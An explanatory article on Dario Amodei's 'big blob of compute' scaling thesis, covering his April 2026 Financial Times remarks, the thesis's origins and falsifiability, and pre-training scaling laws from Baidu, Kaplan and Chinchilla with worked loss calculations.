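# Dario Amodei's "big blob of compute" thesis and its April 2026 restatement

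## What did Amodei tell the Financial Times in April 2026?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. The "big blob of compute" is his name for a hypothesis, which he dates to 2017, that compute and a handful of other inputs largely determine how capable a model becomes, and that clever new methods matter far less. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in the chips, electricity or money used to supply it.

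In April 2026, Amodei restated his "big blob of compute" thesis over lunch with a Financial Times journalist. He thought scaling could still take AI much further. "There's no end to the rainbow. There's just the rainbow," he said. He also said, "We don't see anything slowing down."

John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor, interviewed Amodei and discusses the meeting in *AI Labs* (2026), an episode of the paper's technology podcast, FT Tech Tonic. The quotations follow the wording in The Decoder's short news item on the interview, *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. A longer account by Lapshin and Kotova for the business site Oninvest agrees on the substance, but its English is a machine translation that renders the blob as a "Big Computing Coma".

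Lapshin and Kotova set the rainbow remark against talk that an AI bubble is about to burst. The Decoder doesn't mention a bubble, and neither account shows Amodei raising the subject. When he was asked about a bubble on stage in December 2025, he separated the technological side from the economic side, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. The safest reading is that the rainbow remark concerns only the technological side. Neither Lapshin and Kotova nor The Decoder includes his best-known phrase, "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of copies of an AI that surpasses Nobel laureates in most fields. He had used that phrase in February in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

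Much of The Decoder's account of the lunch concerns work. Amodei said AI can only "diffuse at the speed of trust", and trust is in short supply. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms and the economy. He conceded that the industry had not yet delivered on its optimistic promises while the warnings were piling up, including his own prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. He did not want companies to play down the threat to jobs, but he wanted AI's benefits to be large enough to help people through the disruption. "We actually have to make it happen," he said of those benefits. By August he was blunter about the public mood. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes him saying people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

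This is consistent with the claim that progress isn't slowing, because a technology can improve faster than it spreads. Amodei had already told Patel that he saw two separate curves, one for the models' capabilities and another, downstream of it, for their adoption. The obstacles to adoption he listed in February were legal review, security permissions, and old software that somebody has to rewrite. Individual developers and young startups adopt a product like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before a large food company does, even though it is just as easy for both to install. Patel called the diffusion argument "cope", an excuse people use when a model can't do the job. He pointed out that an AI can read a firm's whole message archive in minutes, which should make it easier to bring in than a new employee.

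### How a model is trained

For lay audiences, Amodei compares making an AI model to a chemical reaction that produces intelligence. In a February 2026 conversation with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, which The Singju Post transcribed, he explained that he used "intelligence" to mean measurable abilities, such as translating, writing code or correctly answering questions about a story.

Language models are trained in stages. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text to predict what comes next. The weights start out random. In the first stage, pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely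 next time. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Researchers measure how badly the model predicts with a number called the loss, and a lower loss is better.

A model has to learn a good deal to predict text well. Amodei gave Patel an example from his work on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, the model would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression that no one had taught it. He stressed that this kind of generalization appeared only once the training text was broad. GPT-1 was trained on a small amount of literary text and did not generalize well to other kinds of writing, but GPT-2, which was trained on pages linked from Reddit, did.

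The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward whatever earns a reward. If the task is to write a program, the model writes many versions, an automatic test checks each one, and the algorithm makes the choices behind the successful versions more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the result. For a task like giving helpful advice, the reward has to come from a less exact measure, such as human ratings. Amodei told Patel that RL began with simple material like maths competitions, then moved to code, and was now spreading to many other tasks, much as pre-training had moved from narrow text to the whole internet.

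Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users or do work, also uses large amounts of compute. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, and inference takes about two. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train on 10 trillion tokens, and about the same number to process 30 trillion tokens for its users.

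"More compute" can therefore mean a bigger pre-training run, longer RL training, or more inference. Amodei doesn't specify which he meant in the published fragments of the FT interview. In February he claimed that both pre-training and RL were still producing gains.

### Three claims in one remark

Two claims sit close together in the rainbow passage, and a further one usually travels with them.

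- **An observation:** progress has not slowed.
- **A forecast:** more scale will go on working.
- **A destination:** the result will be a country of geniuses in a data center.

The observation needs a measure because test scores, the length of job an AI can finish alone and a company's sales can all change at different speeds, but neither retelling includes one. The "we" also matters, because Anthropic's staff see training runs and unreleased models that outsiders do not. Amodei may well know more than his critics, but they have no way to check what he sees inside the company.

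Even if the observation is correct, the forecast remains uncertain, because past results don't show where the trend will stop. Progress could also stall while the trend still holds. If each step of improvement takes ten times as much compute as the one before, there may eventually not be enough chips, power or money for the next step.

To become a country of geniuses, models would have to improve at everything geniuses do, including work that no automatic test can mark. Amodei told Patel that his one bit of fundamental doubt was about such work. He was very confident about tasks with a checkable result, and slightly less so about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the order of the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He said that if he turned out to be wrong, models would master the checkable tasks and much of that skill would carry over to the others, but they would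 never fully master those. He still put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%.

### "Near the end of the exponential"

Two months before the FT published its lunch interview with him, Amodei had told Patel that "we are near the end of the exponential". That seems to contradict his image of a rainbow with no end. An exponential quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Mathematically, it can do so forever, so people who talk about an exponential ending generally mean that growth is about to flatten.

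Amodei meant that human-like AI was close, not that progress was about to stall. He had just described the models' climb from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and on to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work, with code further along. This had gone as he expected, give or take a year or two. He was surprised that so few people outside the field had noticed how close the end was, and he found it "absolutely wild" that they were still arguing about the same old political issues. That complaint would be odd if he thought the technology was about to stall. Patel also took him to mean that human-like AI was close, and asked why he thought a human-like agent was one year away and not ten.

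The end here is the top of the human scale, the point beyond which AI can no longer be compared with students and professors. On that reading, Amodei said in both February and April that progress continues, and in February he also gave a view of how near a particular milestone was.

"Exponential" is a questionable description here, because levels of schooling have no measured size, and nobody can say whether the step from college student to PhD is the same multiple as the step before it. In the Patel interview, the exponential that came with figures was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year. Amodei said that growth obviously couldn't go on forever and guessed it would slow somewhat during 2026.

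Amodei kept using the word "exponential" through the year but came to draw a different lesson from it. In September, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"*, he described the pace as a reason "to slow down". He wanted the industry to slow down, which would make little sense if he thought the technology was slowing down by itself.

### Anthropic in April 2026

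Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with the stated aim of making AI safer. By that spring it was, in Thornhill's phrase on the podcast, the "company of the moment". It had focused on business customers from early on, and Claude Code had done very well with programmers. It had also just built a model it would not release to the public.

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Christina Criddle, the FT's AI correspondent, explains in FT Tech Tonic that Anthropic had intended it as the next general version of Claude, but found in testing that it was unusually good at breaking into software. According to Lapshin and Kotova, Anthropic said the model had identified thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, some 27 years old, in operating systems and web browsers. The company gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems first. Amodei expected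 Chinese developers and makers of open models to match it within six to twelve months. On April 17, the Associated Press reported that the White House chief of staff would meet Amodei about the model, in a story archived in Fortune's *Dario Amodei* coverage.

Mythos gave Amodei good new evidence for the view that nothing was slowing down, because a general-purpose model had turned out to have a dangerous specialist skill. It is harder to say how big a leap it was. Criddle thought that many earlier models, including Anthropic's own, could already find flaws, and that the significant change was the ability to write working attacks to exploit them. Cynics suspected a sales pitch, and Amodei laughed when Thornhill put that to him. The Economist's *Mythical monster* judged the restricted release sensible but also noted the commercial upside for Anthropic, which would cover the first $100 million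 of the partners' costs and later charge them five times the price of its previous model, Opus.

Anthropic needed a lot of money. A briefing that ran alongside The Information's *Anthropic's Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It's Also a Budget Buster* reported on April 20 that Amazon would invest up to $25 billion, on top of an earlier $8 billion. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and Thornhill doubted that it could go public while that dispute continued. He said that staying at the frontier takes massive amounts of capital, compute and data, and that a company without a rich parent can get them only by having "a very convincing financial story".

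Amodei's claim that "there's no end to the rainbow" supports the case for investing in compute, because investors would lose their main reason to pay for more of it if it stopped producing more capability. Critics in Silicon Valley had already remarked on how well Amodei's principles fit Anthropic's commercial interests. Fortune (2026) had described his January essay on the dangers of AI as partly a "novella-length marketing message", but added that this did not make him insincere.

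However, Amodei also has a financial reason not to be overconfident in his forecast, since overconfidence would lead him to order too much hardware. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he was spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies because even a slight miscalculation could sink Anthropic. His belief also predates his financial stake, since he wrote down the big blob of compute hypothesis as a researcher at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed.

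## What does the "big blob of compute" thesis claim?

Amodei gave his fullest public account of the thesis in his February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that cleverness, special techniques and the hunt for new methods don't matter very much, and that "there are only a few things that matter." He thought he had originally listed seven. If a lab supplies enough of each, a fairly plain learning system should keep getting more capable.

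Amodei meant the thesis to cover more than language models. When he wrote it down, some researchers were scaling up reinforcement learning to play Go and the video game Dota, others were working on robots, and others treated reasoning as a problem separate from language. He bet that these areas didn't each need their own methods, although it was reasonable to think they did.

Big Technology (2025), in a profile of Amodei, called him "perhaps the purest believer" in scaling among the leaders of AI research. It contrasted him with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who thought human-level AI would take further breakthroughs.

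### The seven factors

The first factor is raw compute. More of it lets a lab train a larger model or train the same one on more text. In November 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that a tiny network learns that a sentence needs nouns and verbs but is terrible at choosing ones that make sense together. A slightly bigger one, he said, writes good sentences but bad paragraphs.

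The next factor is the quantity of data. A large model trained on too few examples starts to memorize them instead of learning what they have in common, which researchers call overfitting. Robotics is Amodei's example of a field short of data. He thought its progress was slow because the data was hard to collect, though many people took the slow progress as evidence against scaling. He saw the usual scaling pattern in the data that did exist.

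The data also has to be good and, above all, broad. Amodei's standard example of data that was too narrow is the literary text GPT-1 was trained on. He also worries about quality. He told Fridman that the internet holds hundreds of trillions of words, but that much of it is repetitive or filler written to attract search engines, and that in future a lot of it may be written by other AI models.

The fourth factor, how long the model trains, overlaps with the first, because training a given model for longer uses more compute. If a lab stops too early, the model hasn't learned all it could from its data, but if the lab keeps training on the same small dataset, the model overfits.

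The objective, or loss function, is the quantity that training optimizes. Amodei wants one that can "scale to the moon", meaning that even a very good model can still learn from it. Predicting the next token works well for this, and the text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to write them. In August 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Patel asked him when he had realized that language was the right place to apply his idea, and Amodei answered with examples. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to do arithmetic. To continue a story in which Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it while she is away, the model has to work out what Mary believes.

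Reinforcement learning also qualifies, because its goals can be made arbitrarily hard. But somebody has to design the reward, which Amodei said in 2023 slows things down. With a poor objective, he said, "you won't get anything". Even with a good objective, training might concentrate on ordinary words, which account for most of the loss, and neglect code, where a few rare tokens can decide whether a program works.

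The last two factors, normalization and conditioning, concern the arithmetic of training. Each layer of a model multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before. Over many layers those numbers can grow very large or shrink to almost nothing, and normalization rescales them to a usable range. Conditioning concerns how training adjusts the weights. If the loss is far more sensitive to some weights than to others, an adjustment small enough to be safe for the sensitive weights barely moves the rest. Amodei's example of a remedy is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that sets a separate step size for each weight. Numerical problems can stall a model even when a lab has plenty of chips and text. Amodei told Fridman that some models had seemed to level off for this reason and improved again once researchers found the fault.

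Amodei had given Patel a somewhat different list in 2023, and he couldn't remember the seventh item.

| August 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | (not listed) |
| Compute | Raw compute |
| Quantity of data | Quantity of data |
| Quality of data | Quality and breadth of data |
| (not listed) | Length of training |
| Loss function | An objective that can scale |
| Symmetries | (not listed) |
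| Conditioning | Normalization and conditioning |

He didn't insist on an exact number. "There could be nine, there could be five," he said, and he called the first group "the key four" after naming five. Swapping the number of parameters for the length of training changes little, because compute is roughly the product of the two.

The loss of "symmetries" matters more. Amodei used the term to mean that a model's architecture should suit the structure of its data. A convolutional network, used for images, applies the same pattern detector across the whole picture, so it can recognize a cat wherever it appears. An LSTM, an older kind of network for text and speech, reads in order and carries forward a limited memory, so it loses information from much earlier in the sequence. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can use any earlier token in its context directly.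 Amodei counted it under symmetries, as an architecture that no longer blocked the compute. The 2026 list has no obvious place for the transformer.

### More than compute

Most of the thesis's list concerns factors other than compute, although the name "big blob of compute" suggests that only compute matters, and Amodei has sometimes put it that way himself. In September 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that he and his future co-founders had believed at OpenAI that "if you pour more compute into these models, they'll get better and better".

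His chemistry comparison is more accurate. He told Fridman that network size, training time and data have to grow together, and that if only one grows, "you run out of the other reagents and the reaction stops". A company that bought ten times as many chips but had no more useful text or tasks to train on would have this problem.

Compute gets most of the attention partly because the other two drivers of AI progress, algorithmic innovation and data, are hard to track. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how much compute well-known AI systems had used, named all three drivers but focused on compute for this reason. It also warned that massive compute sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of existing algorithms.

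A lab also can't use the thesis to work out which ingredient it is short of. Amodei himself got this partly wrong. After GPT-3 in 2020, he thought language models had captured much of the essence of language, and wondered whether reinforcement learning would be a more efficient use of compute than making them bigger. Plain scaling kept working for longer than he had expected.

The thesis is also about ability, and Amodei doesn't extend it to good behavior. He told Patel in 2023 that predicting text teaches a model facts about the world but doesn't determine what the model should value, so he didn't expect good values to emerge from scale.

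### Where the idea came from

The idea began with Amodei's work on speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu, which he joined in November 2014. His team, led by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, had plenty of data and chips. Amodei was a biophysicist and new to the field, and his job was to build the best speech recognizer he could. People around him kept saying that the field lacked the right algorithms. He tried the simplest experiments available, which were adding layers to the network, adding data, and training for longer. The recognizer improved each time.

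Amodei told Fridman that he hadn't measured these effects precisely at the time. But Deep Speech 2, the paper the team published in 2015, showed performance on speech improving with model size, according to Big Technology. "I saw these very smooth trends," Amodei said. At first he assumed they were specific to speech. Over the next few years he saw the same pattern in Dota and robotics. Around the time OpenAI started, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told him that "the models, they just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that a researcher's job was mostly to remove obstacles to that learning.

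He then wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017, and in the 2023 interview he placed it at about the same time as the first transformer paper, which appeared in June 2017, though he couldn't say which came first. But he told Patel in 2026 that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have been thinking of GPT-1's early results, which he could have seen inside OpenAI well before the release. Otherwise, one of the dates is off by about a year.

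Reading the original document would settle this, but Amodei doesn't appear to have released it. In August 2023 he told Patel that it still wasn't public and that he should probably release it "for historical reasons", though he thought no one would learn anything new from it by then. Everything known about its contents therefore comes from his own recollections years later, which differ between the two lists.

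Amodei has also given different accounts of how sure he was. He told Fridman that he "really got conviction" between 2014 and 2017. He told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 it was "a 50/50 thing". Both can be true if he was confident that models would keep improving but much less confident about how far that would take them.

Amodei has said that Sutskever may have reached the idea before he did, and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, may have been the first person to really understand it.

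### "The Bitter Lesson"

Amodei says his hypothesis is "basically the same" as the one in "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over decades of AI research, general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition, the field where Amodei started.

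Sutton and Amodei both distrust hand-built expertise, and both argue from past results more than from any theory of why scale works. They differ mainly in that Sutton was advising researchers on which kinds of method to pursue over the long run, as computation gets cheaper, while Amodei's list is closer to a recipe. He adds that the data must be broad, the objective must remain useful, and the numerics must stay stable. An engineer whose model has stopped improving could check each item on the list for the fault.

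Agreeing with Sutton's lesson doesn't commit anyone to today's language models, and Sutton himself has become a critic of them.

### Barriers that "dissolve"

If the thesis is right, many of the problems that people find in AI models should go away without special solutions. Amodei told Patel that the history of the field is full of supposed barriers that "end up kind of dissolving within the big blob of compute". In his account, people first asked how a model could keep track of nouns and verbs. Then they said it could master syntax but not meaning, an argument he associates with the linguist Noam Chomsky. Later they said models couldn't write a coherent paragraph, and then that models couldn't reason, until the models became good at code and maths.

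Amodei has a rough explanation for this, which he told Fridman was "pure speculation". Language contains a few very common patterns and many rarer, subtler ones, and a bigger network learns more of the rare ones. On this view, grammar, meaning and the thread of an argument lie on one continuum, and a model needs no new kind of mechanism to move from one to the next.

By mid-2025 the objection was that AI couldn't make new discoveries. On Cheeky Pint, the podcast of the Stripe co-founder John Collison, Amodei answered that he thought a Nobel-winning discovery differed only in degree from an everyday new idea, such as steadying a wobbly table with a coaster without ever having seen it done. He also treated continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work after training and retain what was learned, as a matter of degree, since models already do a little of it within a single conversation.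 The belief in a fundamental barrier reminded him of vitalism, the 19th-century doctrine that living things are made of a different kind of matter from everything else.

This track record deserves some weight because people raised these objections before models did the things in question. But a list of barriers that models have overcome leaves out those that remain. Amodei conceded to Patel that some barriers are real, including the need for data and perhaps continual learning. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that scaling alone overcomes some barriers, but researchers have to find a way around others. Finding a way around a barrier sounds much like inventing a new method. For example, models improved at reasoning partly because labs added reinforcement learning on top of pre-training. Amodei can reply that his list already included reinforcement learning as an objective.

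### What would count against it?

Amodei doesn't treat further progress as guaranteed. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he gave a 20 to 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that continued progress "is not certain" but that a decade-long record supports it.

A halt wouldn't necessarily refute him, though, because the thesis predicts that models will stop improving if an ingredient such as chips or useful text runs out. When Patel asked him in 2023 how he would explain a plateau below human level, Amodei mentioned shortages of data and compute, and then the wrong architecture. He added that if a much bigger model were no better than the last one, even after the lab had tried every architecture, he would blame the objective. A year later he told Fridman that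 the cause of a plateau might be a missing optimization method.

Nearly all of these explanations are already on one of his two lists, so a defender of the thesis can almost always find an ingredient to blame. This is especially easy with data quality and the objective, because researchers have no agreed measure of either and judge both largely by how well the finished model performs. If a model's performance is the only evidence of whether its data was good, a defender can blame any failure on bad data, and no result could disprove the thesis.

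New inventions raise a similar problem. Patel objected in 2023 that if labs had merely scaled up LSTMs, they wouldn't have arrived at Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time. Amodei agreed that LSTMs get in the way, but he saw the transformer as removing a hindrance rather than adding power. That may be a fair description of the transformer, but if every successful invention counts as the removal of a hindrance, no invention could ever show that cleverness matters. Amodei also thought that another invention on the scale of the transformer was possible but would probably not speed progress up by much. Researchers can test that prediction by measuring how much compute new methods save.

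Still, the thesis was risky when Amodei wrote it. A system trained to predict the next word might have learned little beyond grammar, or programming might have required a separately designed reasoning module. Either result would have been strong evidence against the thesis, but neither happened. Amodei also didn't add reinforcement learning later to defend the thesis, since he had mentioned it to Patel in August 2023, a year before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

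A new learning algorithm that matched the best models with a tiny fraction of their compute and data would damage the thesis more than any other discovery today. Human learning is some evidence that such an algorithm could exist. Amodei estimated in 2023 that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while models were training on hundreds of billions to trillions. He called the gap "one of the remaining mysteries" and has since said that it probably doesn't matter. If a small team worked out how people learn from so few words and overtook companies with enormous data centers, it would be very hard to keep claiming that cleverness counts for little.

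A long plateau would be weaker evidence against the thesis, but it would get stronger as failures accumulated. Suppose several labs increased compute, data and model size together, using recipes that had worked before, and their models did not improve. A numerical fault could easily explain one failed run, but it would not be a believable explanation for a few years of failed runs at different companies.

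Scaling laws are easier to test than the thesis as a whole, because a lab can predict a large model's loss before training it. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that such predictions are sometimes right to several significant figures. He found it much harder to predict when a model would learn a particular skill, such as arithmetic or programming. He compared this to the weather, where you can predict the averages but not a given day.

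## How does more compute improve pre-training, and by how much?

More compute lowers a model's loss in pre-training, along a shallow curve that is regular enough for a lab to plan by. On the best-known estimate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Amodei and other OpenAI researchers published that estimate in 2020, about three years after he says he wrote down his hypothesis.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how to calculate the loss. You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. You do the same for every other token in the test text, and the average of the results is the loss. A token that the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, one it gave a 10% chance adds 2.30, and one it gave a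 100% chance adds nothing. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

The curve is a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. The exponent sets how steep the curve is. For language models it is close to 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. With an exponent of 0.5, the same increase would cut it by 68%.

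### Baidu's learning curves

The first broad measurements came from Baidu, where Amodei had watched speech recognizers improve as they grew. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. One of the few earlier experiments they could build on was in Deep Speech 2, the paper by Amodei's team, where the errors of a fixed-size model fell as a power law of the amount of training data.

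For each task, they cut a large dataset into portions, each roughly twice the size of the one before. They searched for the model size that did best on each portion, and scored every model on the same held-out examples. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

Error followed a power law in all four areas, but the slopes were very different. According to the fitted exponents, ten times as much data halves the error in speech recognition, cuts it by about a quarter in translation, and lowers the loss of a word-predicting model by only 14%. Theory had suggested much steeper curves, with exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues couldn't explain the gap.

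Their most useful result for Amodei's thesis was that a better model design moved the whole curve down without making it steeper. LSTMs of two and four layers and the quite differently built recurrent highway networks all had almost exactly the same exponent, about 0.066. A better training algorithm had much the same effect. Adam gave character-predicting models a loss about 5% lower than a simpler method did, on nearly the same slope.

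That fits the view that clever methods don't change the basic rate of learning. But the curve is so shallow that a lab would need about 1.7 times as much data to get the same 5% improvement from data alone. The flatter the curve, the more compute or data a good method can save, which is a problem for anyone who uses scaling laws to argue that methods hardly matter.

### The 2020 scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) did the same for transformers and added model size and compute. Amodei was listed last of the ten authors, and the paper credits him with guidance throughout the project. Jared Kaplan, its first author, later co-founded Anthropic with him.

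The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To isolate the effect of one input, the team made sure the others weren't limiting the model's performance.

| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
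|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The formula for compute is L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. The constant cancels when we compare the losses at two budgets. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.891. A budget 1.4 times as large lowers the loss by 1.7%, which would be easy to miss when using the model. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

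Compute has the smallest exponent partly because a lab has to divide it between model size and data. A lab with ten times as much compute can't train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data.

Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of the network while holding its size fixed, and the loss hardly changed. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of a 48-layer model's loss. This was good evidence for Amodei's claim that design details matter little, though only for variations on a transformer.

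"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found no sign of its trends levelling off, but said they eventually must, because no model can predict text perfectly. Far beyond the tested range, its equations also conflicted. The paper's method for using more compute added so little training text that the compute formula eventually predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The two predictions crossed at around 10,000 petaflop-days, or 9 × 10²³ operations, for a model with about a trillion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. The paper cautioned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way, and conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where transformers had learned all they reliably could from text.

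### Chinchilla's correction

Within two years, DeepMind trained models with nearly that much compute and found that Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to divide it between model size and training text. They had advised a lab with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The field had followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

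In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times as much compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large.

They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Labs lower it gradually over a run, and the model does best if the rate reaches its lowest point as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and estimated the loss of a shorter run from the loss partway through a long one, before the rate had come down. This made shorter runs look less effective than they would have been with a properly set schedule, which contributed to the advice to put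 most new compute into larger models. Most of their models were also very small, and the best balance between model size and data shifts slightly as models grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the correction at full scale. They used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion), on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. The two runs also differed in smaller ways, such as the version of the Adam algorithm, so the balance of size and data may not explain all of the improvement.

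They summed up their runs in a formula with three parts:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training data.

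The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's second term is larger because the model is smaller, but its third term is much lower because it was trained on more text. By this formula, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could not reach Chinchilla's loss with any number of parameters, because the first and third terms alone add up to 1.941, and Chinchilla's total is 1.937.

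A gap of 0.06 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises only from about 13.6% to 14.4%, but the same change in recipe raised the MMLU score by nearly eight points.

This episode partly supports each side of the argument about the thesis. Amodei's chemistry comparison holds up well, since Gopher had too little of one ingredient, data. But two models with the same compute performed clearly differently because somebody had found a better way to use it. The new recipe also removes most of the conflict in the 2020 equations. If data grows as the square root of compute, the data formula implies an exponent of about 0.048 for compute, almost the same as the 0.050 measured directly.

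Hoffmann and colleagues sought the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies only to that goal. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which they noted is lower for a smaller model. A company that expects many users therefore has reason to train a smaller model on far more text.

The formula is less reliable than the general advice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways, and the estimate based on this formula diverges from the other two as models get larger. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the other two methods give 216 and 292 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 1,425 trillion. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed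 the data from a published chart and refitted the formula. Their version agreed with the other two methods and put the loss floor at about 1.82 instead of 1.69.

### What "no end" means on this curve

Suppose a lab starts from Chinchilla and keeps multiplying its compute by ten, dividing each increase equally between model size and text. The 2022 formula predicts these losses:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
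|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 10 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 | 0.025 |

Amodei's claim that the rainbow has no end is defensible in the sense that the predicted loss falls with every row of the table, and would keep falling however many rows were added. But each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by only about 70% as much. The predicted loss never falls below 1.69.

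The 11% rule and this table can't both keep holding as compute grows. Two cuts of 11% would take Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.54, well under the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor, which describes small models fairly well because their loss is still far above it. A lab that extended that line to today's models would overestimate the improvement from more compute.

It is hard to say how much the floor matters, partly because nobody knows exactly where it is. The last three rows of the table fall below the floor that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. The floor also depends on the text. Code is more predictable than prose, for instance, and Chinchilla needed about half as many bits per character for GitHub code as for books.

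A floor on loss does not imply a limit on ability. Some of the loss comes from chance, like whether a writer chose "big" or "large", and a model gains nothing useful from guessing that. Reducing the loss above the floor may require abilities such as grasping a proof or spotting a bug. Each tenfold step in the table removes about 29% of the loss above the floor, compared with about 3% of the total. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it could improve quality significantly.

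For years, outsiders had little idea whether the largest companies' losses were still falling along the curve. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of AI's varied methods harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, learning to predict a very large body of data. This is close to Amodei's view.

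The test text was code from OpenAI's own systems that the models hadn't trained on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced major results in mathematics about 0.76. These numbers are lower than Chinchilla's because the text and the tokens are different, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

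*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. On this evidence, OpenAI's pre-training progress had just sped up when Amodei told the FT in April that nothing was slowing down.

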